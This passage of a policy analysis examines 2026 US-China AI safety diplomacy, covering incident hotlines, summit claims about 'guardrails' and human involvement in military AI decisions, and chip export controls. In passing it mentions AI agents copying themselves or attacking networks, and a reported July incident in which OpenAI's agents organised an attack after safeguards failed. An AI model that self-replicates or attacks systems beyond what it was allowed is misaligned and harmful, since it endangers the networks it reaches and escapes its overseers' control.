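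Lines of communication between the United States and China have a worse record. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take his calls. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues.

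A delay of several hours would be more serious in an AI incident, because agents can copy themselves or attack many networks in that time. China also tends to refuse contact when it is angry, as it probably would be in a serious incident. The risk is smaller if technical staff on both sides run the channel and test it every week than if a vice premier has to decide whether to answer. The governments have not said which kind of channel they are building.

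### Shenzhen, 19 November

The Shenzhen meeting produced stronger claims about AI than the earlier summits, but less in writing. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". Without a text, it is impossible to know whether those guardrails would apply to training new models, releasing them or using them.

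The Chinese government's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi again wanted AI to stay under human control and called on the two countries to address its security risks.

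Trump rejected global rules for AI on the same day. That doesn't contradict his remark about guardrails, since he could accept rules with China that he wouldn't accept from the United Nations. But according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, an objection that would also apply to a limit on only the two countries.

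Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told an interviewer the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would go well beyond their countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But later in the interview he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation". That narrower version might allow an AI system to choose which truck to hit without human involvement, which the broader version would forbid.

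The word "involved" is also broad. It covers both an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute and one who orders an operation and lets the software run it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that the two countries supplement their nuclear statement with detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk, and such procedures would help here too.

Bessent's account is the only evidence for the military agreement. He was close to the negotiations and had little reason to invent it, but he presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The agreement would be much more credible if the Chinese government confirmed it in its own words.

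Officials were supposed to hold the next session of the AI dialogue in November. In late September, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the session had taken place. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the session.

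### Were chips part of the bargain?

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip controls during the year's AI talks. Around the time of the Beijing summit, it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, Lawder reported. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules. The new restrictions also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

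The US government has taken a step from Amodei's September plan that Chinese state media called containment, but it hasn't adopted the part that would slow American companies.

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged in May that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. China got little relief from chip controls, but Xi still urged cooperation on AI safety three days after they became stricter. This is modest evidence that Beijing values the AI talks for reasons besides chip controls, though good relations with Trump also help it on tariffs and Taiwan.

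Experts disagree about whether to link chip controls to the safety talks. According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, warned that denying China chips would make technical talks on safety harder. So far the talks have continued despite stricter controls, but they haven't required anything difficult of either side. Chinese negotiators may be less accommodating if Washington asks to inspect a data centre.

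The H200 may be a weak inducement. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders because China was building up its own chip industry. That seems odd, since Chinese developers often complain of a shortage of computing power. Beijing may prefer to protect its own chip makers, or may be holding out for something better. Either way, an American offer would probably have to include more advanced chips, and Bessent said Trump had taken "a very firm line" against that.

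### A first step, or no restraint at all?

Concordia AI's newsletter argued for optimism in May, saying that the new dialogue would end a two-year freeze and crediting the previous dialogue with the nuclear statement. After the Washington summit, analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating. A Chinese expert quoted by China Daily said that cooperation "is not a concession" and compared it with how Washington and Moscow reduced nuclear risks while competing fiercely.

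That remark explains why the channel was possible and why it reveals little about restraint. Even a government determined to win the AI race doesn't want an accident to start a war, so it has good reason to agree to a channel. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented governments, 300 are willing to hold back. If 95% of those 300 and 90% of the other 700 would accept an incident channel, then 285 willing and 630 unwilling governments accept it. Knowing that a government accepted the channel therefore raises the chance that it is willing to hold back only from 30% to 31%.

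Other analysts, interviewed by ABC News, thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Asia Society had warned that unless agencies could evaluate models and act on the results, the leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process". The September agreement fits that warning quite well. Semafor found that some sceptics in Washington thought a dialogue could backfire, and that opinion there didn't divide neatly along party lines.

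The channel could still help mutual restraint indirectly. If Washington explained to Beijing how OpenAI's agents had organised their attack in July, Chinese officials would learn more about the danger than they could from speeches. Several such reports might convince both governments that racing was more dangerous than they had thought. But a report might also show one side that its rival was closer behind than it had believed, which in the model by Armstrong and colleagues leads developers to cut precautions. Officials could reduce that risk by describing how the safeguards failed and leaving out what else the AI system could do.

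The incident channel would not slow AI development, because a country could report every accident within an hour and still train larger models at full speed. A slowdown would require a different kind of agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could complete the channel by defining an incident and naming an office on each side to answer calls.
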